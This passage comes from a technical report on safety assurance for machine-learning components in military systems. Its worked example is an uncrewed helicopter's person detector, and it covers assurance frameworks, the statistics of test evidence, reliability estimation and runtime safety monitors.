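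That margin applies only to the pictures the testers used, and only if the simulated dust resembles real dust. Bloomfield and colleagues go further and argue that robustness around individual inputs provides no evidence for the robustness of a whole system. They suspect that some vision models may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. Paterson and colleagues see more value in such proofs but agree that the proofs can fail to capture what a requirement means and don't yet work for many industrial-sized networks. For the helicopter, it seems best to treat the proof as a supplement to real pictures of dust.

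Verification is only as good as the choice of cases, and how many pictures the testers need is a separate statistical question. Test pictures also lose some of their value once used. If the model fails and the developers learn why, they may fix its behaviour only on those pictures, so the next round of testing needs new ones.

### Deployment

A model that passed its verification tests on a powerful office computer may behave differently in the helicopter. To fit it on a small processor, engineers often store its parameters less precisely, for example by rounding each to one of 256 values. If this raised the number of missed people from 2 to 12 in every 10,000 occupied pictures, the model would exceed its limit of 10. The supplier therefore has to repeat the tests on the real hardware.

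The supplier also keeps a log of the assumptions on which the model's safety depends. For the helicopter, one would be that it hovers for five seconds. If another team later cuts the hover to two seconds to save fuel, the model will have four chances to detect a person instead of ten. This change is easy to overlook because nobody will have changed the model itself.

Some problems appear only in service. Paterson and colleagues recommend monitoring the component as it runs, with a fallback if it stops meeting its requirements, and periodically reviewing whether those requirements are still right. They describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Deployment revealed that it could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this hazard, so the team had to return to scoping.

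### Does the intent survive?

Nobody can trace a requirement line by line into a learned component, so traceability ends at the data. Banks and Ashmore suggest that this is partly unavoidable, because if developers could describe the exact behaviour they wanted, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related task.

Rob Ashmore's *The importance of intent* (2019), a short article for the University of York, proposes a way to deal with the gap. Its example is a requirement for conventionally written software, that an aircraft's thrust reversers should be available only on the ground. Designers might fit a switch to each main wheel strut and treat the aircraft as landed when both switches detect weight. But a switch can break, so they might also accept one switch and a spinning wheel. In a crosswind, however, the aircraft may touch down on one side first, and on a wet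 runway a wheel may slide without turning.

The designers discover these cases by thinking about what the requirement is for, and they can do this even if they never break it down into code. Ashmore suggests asking two questions about each case: how do the training data represent it, and how does verification address it? For the helicopter, the answers might look like this:

| Case | Training data | Verification |
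|---|---|---|
| Soldier lying still in camouflage | Staged pictures on grass and sand | New pictures from another site |
| Casualty on a stretcher, under a blanket | None | Staged pictures with dummies |
| Dust from the rotor | Computer-generated dust on clear pictures | Real dust from test flights |
| Chipped camera lens | None | None; the ground crew inspects the lens before each flight |
| Person who runs in after the last picture | Impossible, because the area really is clear | Impossible; the helicopter has to keep looking as it descends |

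The last row shows a fault in the requirement, not in the model. The troops want nobody underneath when the helicopter lands, but the model only has to assess ten pictures taken from a hover at 30 metres. The helicopter could therefore land on somebody even if the model passed every test.

Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, for the helicopter or for the thrust reversers. If a reviewer later thinks of a forgotten case, they can check it against the thrust reversers' written rule, but the helicopter's supplier would have to test the model. Including a listed case in the training data doesn't ensure that the model has learned it.

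The supplier can still make a reasonable argument by showing that people with relevant experience searched methodically for cases, that each case has data or some other safeguard, and that independent tests gave good results. Much of this argument is about how thoroughly people worked. It resembles an assurance level in that respect, but lacks the long experience that supports assurance levels.

### How AMLAS fits the objectives of 00-55

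A supplier to the Ministry still has to meet the six objectives in 00-55, and AMLAS covers them unevenly.

| Objective in 00-55 | Main AMLAS stages | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Define requirements that manage the software's part in hazards | Scoping | Partial |
| Preserve the intent of requirements when breaking them down | Safety requirements, data | Good in outline, but reliant on judgement |
| Demonstrate that the software satisfies them | Learning, verification, deployment | Good for the conditions covered |
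| Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including in the use of data | Data, verification, deployment | Loose |
| Establish confidence in proportion to risk | None in particular | Loose |
| Address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour | Deployment, for updates only | Mostly missing |

AMLAS only partly fits the first objective because it takes the system's safety requirements as given. The supplier needs another method to derive them, such as York's companion guide for whole systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026).

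The objective on hazardous behaviour is harder to meet. In AMLAS, testers mainly check the model against existing requirements, whereas 00-55 also covers dangerous behaviour that nobody anticipated. An adversarial test team may come across some of it, but no stage of AMLAS is mainly meant to find new hazards. The prostate cancer team found one only after deployment had begun.

AMLAS also has no scale for proportionate confidence. Every stage includes a justification that the work was sufficient, but a supplier can't look up how much more evidence it needs if a helicopter will land among troops rather than in an empty field.

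A supplier can repeat the deployment stage for each new version of a fixed model, but that would not work for an adaptive system, such as a helicopter that retrained itself between flights. Paterson and colleagues list continuous assurance and learning without labelled examples as future work, and large language models were not their main concern.

The first five objectives closely match a set of general software safety principles against which Banks and Ashmore judged machine learning in 2019. They thought practice at the time could adequately satisfy only two of the principles, those on identifying system requirements and on proportionate confidence. Their view on proportionate confidence is surprising, because confidence in a component has to come largely from evidence that it satisfies the other principles. AMLAS concentrates on two principles that they thought machine learning failed,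 preserving intent and demonstrating that the software meets its requirements. It gives suppliers an orderly way to present evidence for both.

### A list of objectives instead of an argument

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for engineers, researchers and regulators, took a different approach in SCSC-153B, its objectives for autonomous systems. The document lists what a developer should be able to show but is not tied to any structure for the safety argument. One objective is "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined", and another is that the system tolerates operational inputs that don't match its training inputs. Each objective comes with a discussion and examples of how a developer might satisfy it.

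The objectives cover three levels. For the helicopter, the lowest level would include the network and its data, and the middle level would include the surrounding design, such as checks that the camera is working. The highest level concerns what the whole aircraft should and should not do. The runner who enters the landing area after the camera takes its last picture is a problem at this level, which AMLAS leaves mostly to other methods.

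SCSC-153B also goes further on two subjects where AMLAS is weak. It includes objectives for adaptation, and it discusses in general terms how a developer can vary its techniques to suit how critical the system is, with a two-level example. The first edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019), had already raised the problem of nightly updates across a fleet, including whether every vehicle should receive the same version at once.

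A list has some of the advantages of a prescriptive rule. A buyer can go through it and ask for evidence on each item, which is easier than noticing that a claim is missing from a diagram. But words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" leave developers to decide what an objective means for their system and to justify that decision, so they still need an argument. A developer could sensibly build the helicopter's case with AMLAS and use the list to look for gaps. The comparison with AMLAS in SCSC-153B would help.

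The objectives have also had little practical testing. By 2022 the Safety Critical Systems Club had applied them to several projects, but it still considered their theoretical basis much stronger than their practical one and did not judge them to be "proven through use".

### Use of AMLAS so far

AMLAS has had more published use. One team completed a full safety argument for a wildfire alert system, built around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Another team, independent of York, applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians and stressed how much the work depended on context and repeated improvement. In defence, the Military Aviation Authority lists AMLAS among the guidance that applicants may consider for certified aircraft. Murali, a safety engineer at Thales, aligned the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS in a 2026 conference talk, *Evaluation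 of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*.

Other ready-made arguments include those in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl. Paterson and colleagues think AMLAS improves on such templates by linking each part of the argument to the development work that produces its evidence.

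These applications show that engineers can follow the method and produce a complete argument, but not that the resulting components fail less often. York's further case studies will give only qualitative insights into whether AMLAS is practical and produces a clear case. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to set precise safety measures for a model, how to justify data requirements on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence remains valid in service. For the helicopter, those questions concern the 99.9 per cent detection rate, the 50 pictures of each combination, and the log of assumptions.

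## How much test evidence a numerical safety claim needs

For a part of a system with a safety function, 00-56 lets the supplier specify a maximum probability of failure instead of a level of design integrity. If that part is a learned component, most of the evidence that its probability of failure stays below the maximum has to come from tests. Making the maximum ten times smaller requires about ten times as many tests.

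### Counting tests without a failure

The uncrewed helicopter's detector must recognise when somebody is in the landing area. One test consists of a whole approach with a person there. The detector passes if it labels at least one of the ten pictures "not clear", because the helicopter then abandons the landing.

Let *p* be the probability that the detector fails such a test. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim that the failure probability is below *p*, the testers need enough tests that a detector as bad as *p* would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

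(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the bottom is very close to −*p*, so the testers need about 3/*p* tests without a failure for 95 per cent confidence, or 4.6/*p* for 99 per cent. The last column of the table below assumes that one helicopter flies a test every ten minutes, day and night.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests without a failure | Time needed |
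|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 57 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 57,000 years |

The first row matches the original requirement for the helicopter. The second would apply if people were in the landing area on one approach in ten instead of one in 100.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a detector that wasn't good enough would have had a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one test. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the detector is good enough.

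If the detector fails once in 30,000 tests, the testers can no longer claim a failure rate of one in 10,000. To allow for one failure, they would have had to plan about 47,000 tests from the start. They can't choose the allowance after seeing the results, because they could keep testing until the figures happened to look good.

There is some precedent for this kind of claim. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that gives guidance for existing software. For software used only occasionally, the table follows the same formula, with 300 failure-free demands for safety integrity level 1 and ten times as many for each further level, up to 300,000 for level 4. For software in frequent or continuous use, the requirement is instead given in failure-free hours, with three billion needed for level 4.

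### Where the formula breaks down

The tests have to resemble real use. Engineers describe real use with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in service, and testers should draw their cases with the same probabilities. Suppose the detector misses one casualty in 100 under a blanket and never misses anybody else. If casualties under blankets make up a tenth of the people it has to detect in service, it will miss one person in 1,000. But if they appear in only 30 of the 30,000 tests, the detector has a 74 per cent chance of passing every test. If it does, the supplier will claim a failure rate that is a tenth of the real one.

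A profile can also change after the tests. Daniels and Tudor give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change from the operating conditions of Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

The tests also have to be independent. The ten pictures from one approach count as one test because they show the same person in the same light. Separate approaches can also be too similar to count as separate tests. If testers fly 100 approaches a day for 300 days, but all the flights on a given day use one site and one group of volunteers, the detector may pass or fail that day's flights together. In the worst case, the 30,000 flights amount to 300 independent tests, which support a claimed failure rate no better than one in 100.

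Salako and Muhammad warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) that small departures from independence can matter a lot. They work through an example in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). An assessor who has some doubt about independence, and assumes the worst, at first becomes more confident as failure-free tests accumulate, but eventually the assessor's confidence falls towards zero. A very long run without a failure may mean that the software is good or that conditions stayed easy throughout.

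The evidence applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If the supplier retrains the detector after 25,000 clean approaches, the count restarts at zero unless the supplier can argue that the change did no harm. A system that retrains every night would never complete the 30,000 tests on any one version.

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody is trying to make the detector fail. An enemy who learns that a certain pattern of netting hides people from the detector can use that pattern every time, however rare it was in the tests. Enemy troops could also lay out dummies to make the helicopter abandon every landing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that this is why reliability and security are separate properties. Analysts can study reliability in a benign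 environment, but to assess security they must consider what an attacker would do.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical claims about software. One of their examples is a program that works perfectly for 65,535 runs and fails on the next because a counter overflows. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, the day before it failed.

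The counter is less of a problem for a fixed model that processes each picture separately, because the model stores nothing from earlier pictures. It could still affect the conventional software around the model. The leap-year example applies fully to learned components, which may also encounter snow for the first time after years of good service.

### The Dstl study of underwater vehicles

Simple counting gives every test equal weight and provides no information about similar inputs that the testers didn't try. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to get more information from the same data. Two of the researchers worked at Dstl, which partly funded the study through a project on underwater vehicles.

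Their method estimates the probability that a model will misclassify the next input it receives in service. It divides all possible inputs into small cells and estimates, for each cell *i*, the probability *u*ᵢ that an input falls in that cell and the probability *e*ᵢ that the model misclassifies an input from it. The overall failure probability is the sum of *u*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ over all cells.

Three very large cells for the helicopter, with invented figures for single pictures, show how this works:

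| Person in the picture | Share of use | Missed by the model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the open | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| In camouflage | 25% | 0.4% | 0.10% |
| Under a blanket | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.67%** |

Most of the misses come from the rarest case. If the forces started collecting casualties and the shares changed to 50, 20 and 30 per cent, the total would rise to 3.1 per cent. The supplier could calculate this without testing the model again, which is an advantage over simple counting.

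The study's own cells are far smaller. Its first example is a set of points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The method has four steps:

1. **Divide the square into cells.** Each cell has to be so small that every point in it has the same correct label. The researchers measured how close points of different classes came to each other and chose cells slightly smaller than that distance, which gave 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells.
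2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** They placed a smooth bump over each point in the data set and added the bumps together. Where the total is high, inputs are common.
3. **Estimate how often the model errs in each cell.** They fed it random points from the cell and counted the wrong answers. If the cell contained a labelled point, that label was the correct answer. If the cell was empty, they took the model's own most common answer as correct. If it contained points with different labels, they assumed that the model always failed there.
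4. **Combine the results.** They multiplied the two estimates for each cell, added up the products, and calculated how uncertain the total was.

The estimated failure probability, which weighted each cell by how often it occurs, was 0.49 per cent. An unweighted average would have been 0.30 per cent. The weighted figure was higher because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

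There are reasons to be careful with the 0.49 per cent. The study assumes that its data represent real use. If they do, the ordinary test error of 1.8 per cent estimates the same probability. Dong and colleagues see the low error within cells as a sign of a robust model, but the treatment of empty cells may explain part of the gap. An empty cell has no data to contradict the model, so a model that gets the whole cell wrong counts as right. The study also reports an upper bound of 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate. Its formula gives about 0.88 per cent with the listed variance, so one of these figures is probably wrong or mislabelled.

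#### From points to pictures

Pictures have too many cells to examine them all. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in a picture, and a picture of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours contains 196,608 values. The researchers therefore used a second neural network to compress each picture into a few numbers, eight in the case of the underwater vehicle. They used these numbers to estimate how common each kind of picture was, then measured the model's errors on small variations of a random sample of pictures.

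They tried this on two standard image collections. On handwritten digits, the estimated failure probability was 0.047 per cent, which fell to 0.018 per cent after adversarial training, in which the model learns from pictures altered to mislead it. On small colour photographs, adversarial training reduced the estimate from 31.5 to 9.7 per cent but raised the ordinary test error from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent.

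The two measures therefore give different answers about which photograph model is better. Which answer is right depends on whether the small variations will occur in service. Dong and colleagues assume that every variation within a cell is equally likely, but concede that real changes, such as those in lighting, may follow a different pattern.

#### The vehicles

The underwater vehicle was a simulated BlueROV2, a small commercial robot. It had to follow a route in a simulated wave tank, inspect objects without hitting them and return to a docking cage. YOLOv3, a widely used detection network, had to recognise six objects: the cage, a pipe, a floating ball, an oil barrel and two kinds of gas container.

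Adversarial training again improved the estimated reliability, but the detector's mean average precision on test pictures fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For the docking cage it fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

The researchers did not conclude that the vehicle was safe enough, because they had no target to compare the estimates with. They suggested using the performance of human divers or remote operators as the standard, but the lack of records could make that difficult. They urged the industry to start collecting such records.

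Dong and colleagues also tested a real ground robot that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced mean average precision on test pictures from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. They warned that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall. A third case used a hospital tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples, which suggests that the calculation works but doesn't test the assumptions behind it.

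#### How the estimate enters the safety argument

The argument begins with a structured review of the whole vehicle, in which specialists consider what would happen if each flow of information were late, missing or wrong. For example, a wrong label from the detector could bring the vehicle too close to a pipeline. They put such chains of events into a fault tree, a diagram that shows how failures of parts combine into a failure of the system. They then work down the tree from a tolerable accident rate to find the highest tolerable failure probability for the detector.

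The supplier then claims, with a stated confidence, that the detector's estimated probability of a misclassification that affects safety is below that figure. The supplier counts only the picture in which an object first appears, so that successive pictures of the same pipe aren't treated as independent inputs. Four supporting arguments cover the four steps of the method.

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, each of which the supplier has to justify for its own product, and they acknowledge problems with several. Training data often don't represent real use, because developers deliberately collect similar numbers of each kind of object. Treating the cell estimates as independent is hard to justify. In some regions the model may perform worse than guesswork, which would make its votes on empty cells worthless. The study also covers only whether the detector names an object correctly,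 not whether it finds the right position, responds in time or keeps track of a moving object.

The main benefit is that a reviewer can see which assumption to challenge. The estimate seems to depend too heavily on those assumptions to support a demanding target on its own.

### Allowing for wrong labels and use outside the operating domain

A different approach treats the model as a black box and adds up what can go wrong around it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car in Germany that must not miss more than two stop signs in 1,000. With 100,000 test pictures of stop signs and a required confidence of 99.99 per cent, the detector would have to miss fewer than 149 of the pictures if nothing else could go wrong.

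But the car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. The researchers can't test everything outside the operating domain, so they treat every stop sign there as missed. If such cases make up 0.05 per cent of use, the tests must show a failure rate below 0.15 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. The supplier can recover some of this margin if the system can detect when its sign recognition is unreliable, or can use satellite positioning to detect when the car has left Germany.

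Wrong labels in the test data also use up some of the margin. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst here too, that every wrong label hides a missed sign. Their illustrative figures, with one wrong label in 1,000, are:

| What the argument includes | Highest failure rate the tests may allow, with perfect labels | The same, with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
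| Use outside the operating domain | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Warnings that detect at least 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Detection of trips abroad | 0.25% | 0.15% |

This calculation shows a limit that the 3/*p* formula leaves out. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the supplier can't claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, even with a billion pictures. To claim one in 10,000, the helicopter's supplier would need almost perfect labels and almost no flights outside the operating domain.

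Any estimate of the share of flights outside the domain has to rely partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues also advise against giving numerical credit to advanced software that detects unfamiliar inputs. Nobody can measure how well it works without a representative sample of everything the designers left out.

The two methods could complement each other. Dong and colleagues examine the model's behaviour in more detail, while Kläs and colleagues include failures that no test of the model would reveal. A supplier with limited time should probably begin with the method from Kläs and colleagues, because its assumptions are easier to check and it is more conservative.

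### Starting from what the assessor already knows

The 3/*p* formula ignores any evidence from before the tests. Bayesian statistics can include it, but the assessor must state a belief about the failure rate before testing, and few assessors could justify a precise one for a new component. Salako and Muhammad use a cautious version, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it.

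Suppose an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the helicopter's detector fails on fewer than one approach in 100,000. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, about 8,300 failure-free approaches would then be enough for 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. An assessor who started only 50 per cent confident would need about 32,700, slightly more than the simple formula requires. Any reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial belief, which is hard to justify for the first learned component of its kind.

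Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper extends the approach to the probability that the software will get through a given number of future uses without failing. Their formula also works if the software has already failed some tests.

In 2026 they examined what happens when the records include a failure but not its kind. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. If the monitor never fails, the distinction makes no difference. But after about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, an assessor who distinguishes the two kinds may need about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times more than an assessor who ignores the distinction would calculate.

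With weaker prior evidence, no number of correct decisions would be enough. If, as far as the assessor knows, a good monitor might never make one kind of error, the assessor has to treat a single error of that kind as a sign of a bad monitor. The helicopter's records should therefore distinguish missed people from false alarms.

Researchers have also begun to apply these ideas to large language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues divide a model's work into fields such as law and coding, and coding into languages such as Python and C++. They weight each part by how often people use it, and let results in one programming language inform the estimate for another. They start from a range of initial beliefs instead of a single one, so the answer is also a range.

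Their method assumes that each task starts in a new session, with no memory of earlier tasks. They say that software agents, which carry memory and results from one step to the next, need a fundamentally different model. A language model that answers separate maintenance questions might fit the method, but one that plans a whole mission would not.

### Which targets tests can reach

Real flights could support the helicopter's original requirement of one miss in 1,000 occupied approaches. They could also support one in 10,000, given several aircraft, varied sites and a detector left unchanged for months. The result would still depend on how well the tests matched real use, so the claim would need an argument for that match as well as a count of approaches and misses.

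Records from service would accumulate slowly. If somebody is in the landing area on one approach in 100, the forces would need three million approaches to obtain 30,000 with somebody there. A fleet of 100 helicopters, each making ten approaches a day, would take about eight years. A single miss in that time would invalidate the claim and might kill somebody.

For a claim of one in a million, simulation is the only practical source of enough tests. Computers could run three million simulated approaches quickly, but the results would show how the detector performs on simulated people. The supplier would then need evidence that the simulation is realistic, and ruling out rare differences from reality would take a similarly large number of real tests. Dong and colleagues accept simulation only if its realism is justified, it covers a broad range of scenarios, and some real testing is also done.

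The strictest civil safety targets are far beyond what testing can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) discusses the usual limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. An assessor who has no prior evidence and sees a system run for some time without failing can expect only an even chance that it will run as long again without failing. An even chance of another billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

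Fixing faults as they are found doesn't remove the need for lengthy testing. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system whose developers corrected each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70, because the common faults had been fixed and the remaining ones took longer to find.

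A good development record adds only limited evidence. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the estimated chance that the eleventh will also succeed is 11/12. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is far too high for a target of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with failure-free tests helps, but still does not provide enough evidence to support that target.

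They were writing about conventional software, but there is no obvious way around these limits for learned components either. They also noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy may require more sophisticated technology. Testing may therefore be enough to show that some defence targets are met. Where it is not, the supplier has to reduce the reliability it needs from the learned component, for instance by adding a conventional monitor that prevents most of the component's errors from causing harm.

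## Safety monitors and limits on what the learned component is trusted to do

Engineers often call the pairing of an unverified component with a conventional monitor the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: an unverified complex controller, a simpler backup controller, a monitor that checks whether the system is about to breach a safety limit, and decision logic that switches between the two controllers. The supplier verifies everything except the complex controller, which operates the system as long as it stays within the limits.

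Nuclear power stations have long had such protection systems. The Military Aviation Authority advises applicants to consider them for learned software, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends them particularly where nobody can fully verify a realistic learned system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports a working version on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner.

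### The parts of a monitor

Suppose the supplier of the uncrewed helicopter adds a monitor to the network that looks for people in the landing area. The monitor has its own computer and a thermal camera, and programmers have written all its software.

The monitor first checks the operating domain. It ignores a "clear" result if the light is poor, the air is dusty or the helicopter is outside the 25 to 35 metres for which engineers trained the network. A photocell can measure the light, but no simple sensor can detect that the ground looks unlike anything in the training pictures.

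The monitor also limits the network to permitting a descent; the network can't set the speed or choose the landing area. If the thermal camera detects anything in that area a few degrees warmer than the ground, the monitor cancels the permission.

The helicopter then needs a fallback action, such as climbing away and returning to base. That action has to be safe whenever the monitor might trigger it, and it may not be if the helicopter is short of fuel or under fire. A helicopter has no option as simple as that of a car, which can usually slow down and stop if it loses all its sensors.

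A remote operator with an abort button could override the network, but would have about five seconds to look at ten small pictures. The operator might also lose the radio link, or stop looking carefully after the network had been right a few hundred times. Because the operator would see the same pictures as the network, both could miss a soldier in camouflage.

### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose that, when somebody is in the landing area, the network misses them on one approach in 100 and the monitor on one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both miss the person on one approach in 100,000:

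1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

But the second number in this calculation should be the monitor's failure rate on the people that the network misses, who are probably the hard ones to find. If the monitor also misses a tenth of those, both fail on one approach in 1,000:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The pair then misses people 100 times as often as the first calculation suggested, although neither part has become worse on its own. This is the worst result possible with these two failure rates, because the pair can't miss more people than the monitor does, which is one in 1,000. The network also misses everyone the monitor misses, so it adds no protection.

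The difference determines how the forces may use the helicopter. It was originally required to miss no more than one person in 1,000, which the pair achieves even in the worst case. To collect casualties, it could miss no more than one in 100,000, so the supplier would have to show that the two parts of the pair are fully independent.

Multiplying would let the supplier test the two parts separately, with a few thousand approaches instead of hundreds of thousands. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory", because the monitor's success rate depends on the component it watches. Testers have to measure that rate when this particular network fails, and a fairly good network fails rarely. The table below uses the 3/*p* rule for 95 per cent confidence.

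| Claim for the monitor on people the network misses | Claim for the pair | Network misses needed, all caught by the monitor | Occupied approaches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Fails on 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Fails on 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |

The last column is the number of approaches needed to test the pair directly, so the supplier saves nothing.

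Kläs and colleagues face the same shortage in their stop sign example. The detector fails on about 200 of 100,000 test pictures. If the monitoring catches 85 of those failures, or 42.5 per cent, the sample is so small that they can claim a detection rate of only 30 per cent at the confidence they require.

### Why independence is hard to claim

The helicopter's monitor has a different sensor, computer and software from the network, which is about as much separation as a designer can arrange. Even so, the same dust can obscure both cameras' views, and a blanket hides a casualty's shape from one camera and some of the body heat from the other. Both systems may also rely on the same height measurement to work out which part of the picture is the landing area.

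Other monitors share more with the component they check. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) presents a University of York method in which a second learned model takes the same inputs as the first and predicts when the first model's output is risky. This monitor could learn which kinds of picture usually lead to risky outputs, but a dirty lens would affect both models. The supplier also can't rely on the network's own confidence score alone because, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains, a network can be highly confident and wrong.

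Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), from the consultancy Adelard, show how much more reliable a group of sensors can appear if engineers assume that they fail independently. On that assumption, two cameras that each miss 15 per cent of vehicles would both miss only about 2 per cent, and five sensors that each find 90 per cent of objects would find 99.1 per cent by majority vote. But if heavy rain blinds all five in 2 per cent of cases, majority voting can't find more than 98 per cent, however many sensors of the same kind the designer adds. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence about shared causes of failure, and consider a limit on how far the failures coincide more realistic than a claim that they never do. In 2020, writing about road vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues had also advised engineers to base such limits on experimental data where possible.

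### What a simple monitor can check

A monitor is most convincing when it can enforce a limit without understanding the scene. Suppose the helicopter must stay above 20 metres until it has permission to land. Its descent is mechanically limited to 4 metres a second, the monitor needs half a second to react, and the helicopter can slow its descent by 2 metres a second every second. In the worst case it falls 2 metres before the monitor acts and another 4 metres while it stops:

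4 × 0.5 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 6 metres

A monitor that takes over at 26 metres will therefore keep the helicopter above 20 metres, whatever the learned component commands. Engineers can show this without estimating how often the network makes mistakes. They do need a reliable height measurement and a correct figure for the braking, both of which they can check in the usual way.

The same reasoning works for some harder problems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that its run-time checks prevent collisions in a modelled group of F-16 fighters, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issue unsafe commands. The checks don't use information about the networks' internals, but they assume that the monitor knows where the aircraft are.

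Recognising a person is harder to monitor, because a monitor that could reliably check the network's answer would have to recognise people itself. If conventional software could do that, the supplier wouldn't need the network. The thermal camera avoids the problem by detecting only whether anything in the landing area is warm. It will therefore also prevent a landing because of a goat, a campfire or a recently parked lorry, and it may fail to detect a person on hot ground.

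A designer can always make a monitor safer by having it refuse more often. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much the monitor reduces availability. For the helicopter, the last would be the landings it abandons unnecessarily. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, still regard the limited performance of monitors as a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which designers normally forbid, and derive conditions under which this does not weaken the safety guarantee.

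Another option is to change how people will use the system so that a simple guard becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest this in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, where they distinguish guards that engineers can assure by conventional means, such as one that keeps a vehicle inside a geofence, from guards that themselves depend on learned perception. The troops could, for example, put a fence around the landing area with a light beam across its only gate. This may be the best engineering solution when the troops have time to build a fence, but they often won't.

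### What has been cleared?

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), a supplier may treat the learned component as not safety-related under IEC 61508 if it establishes sufficient independence between that component and the monitor. The monitor then takes on the safety integrity level that the learned component would have had. The supplier must first analyse how a single cause could make both fail and how a failure in one could spread to the other, and remove the underlying causes.

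This is a good solution for the height limit. The accountable person clears a conventional monitor, and it does not matter how obscure the network is because nothing in the argument depends on it. The network is still useful because it flies the helicopter well inside the limits.

The landing area is less straightforward. If the thermal monitor misses only one person in 1,000, it meets the original requirement alone, and the accountable person has in effect cleared the thermal camera rather than the network. The network may still be worth carrying, since it will probably catch some people the monitor misses, and the duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable may require it.

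If a weaker monitor misses one person in 100, as the network does, the pair could miss anything from one in 10,000 to one in 100. To meet the requirement of one in 1,000, the monitor has to catch at least nine in ten of the people the network misses. The network is then safety-related again, so the supplier needs evidence about its failures. A monitor can remove the difficulty of clearing learned software when the safety limit is simple to measure. For perception, a monitor makes the claim for the network less demanding, but the supplier also has to make a claim about how the two fail together.

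### Adelard's templates for Dstl

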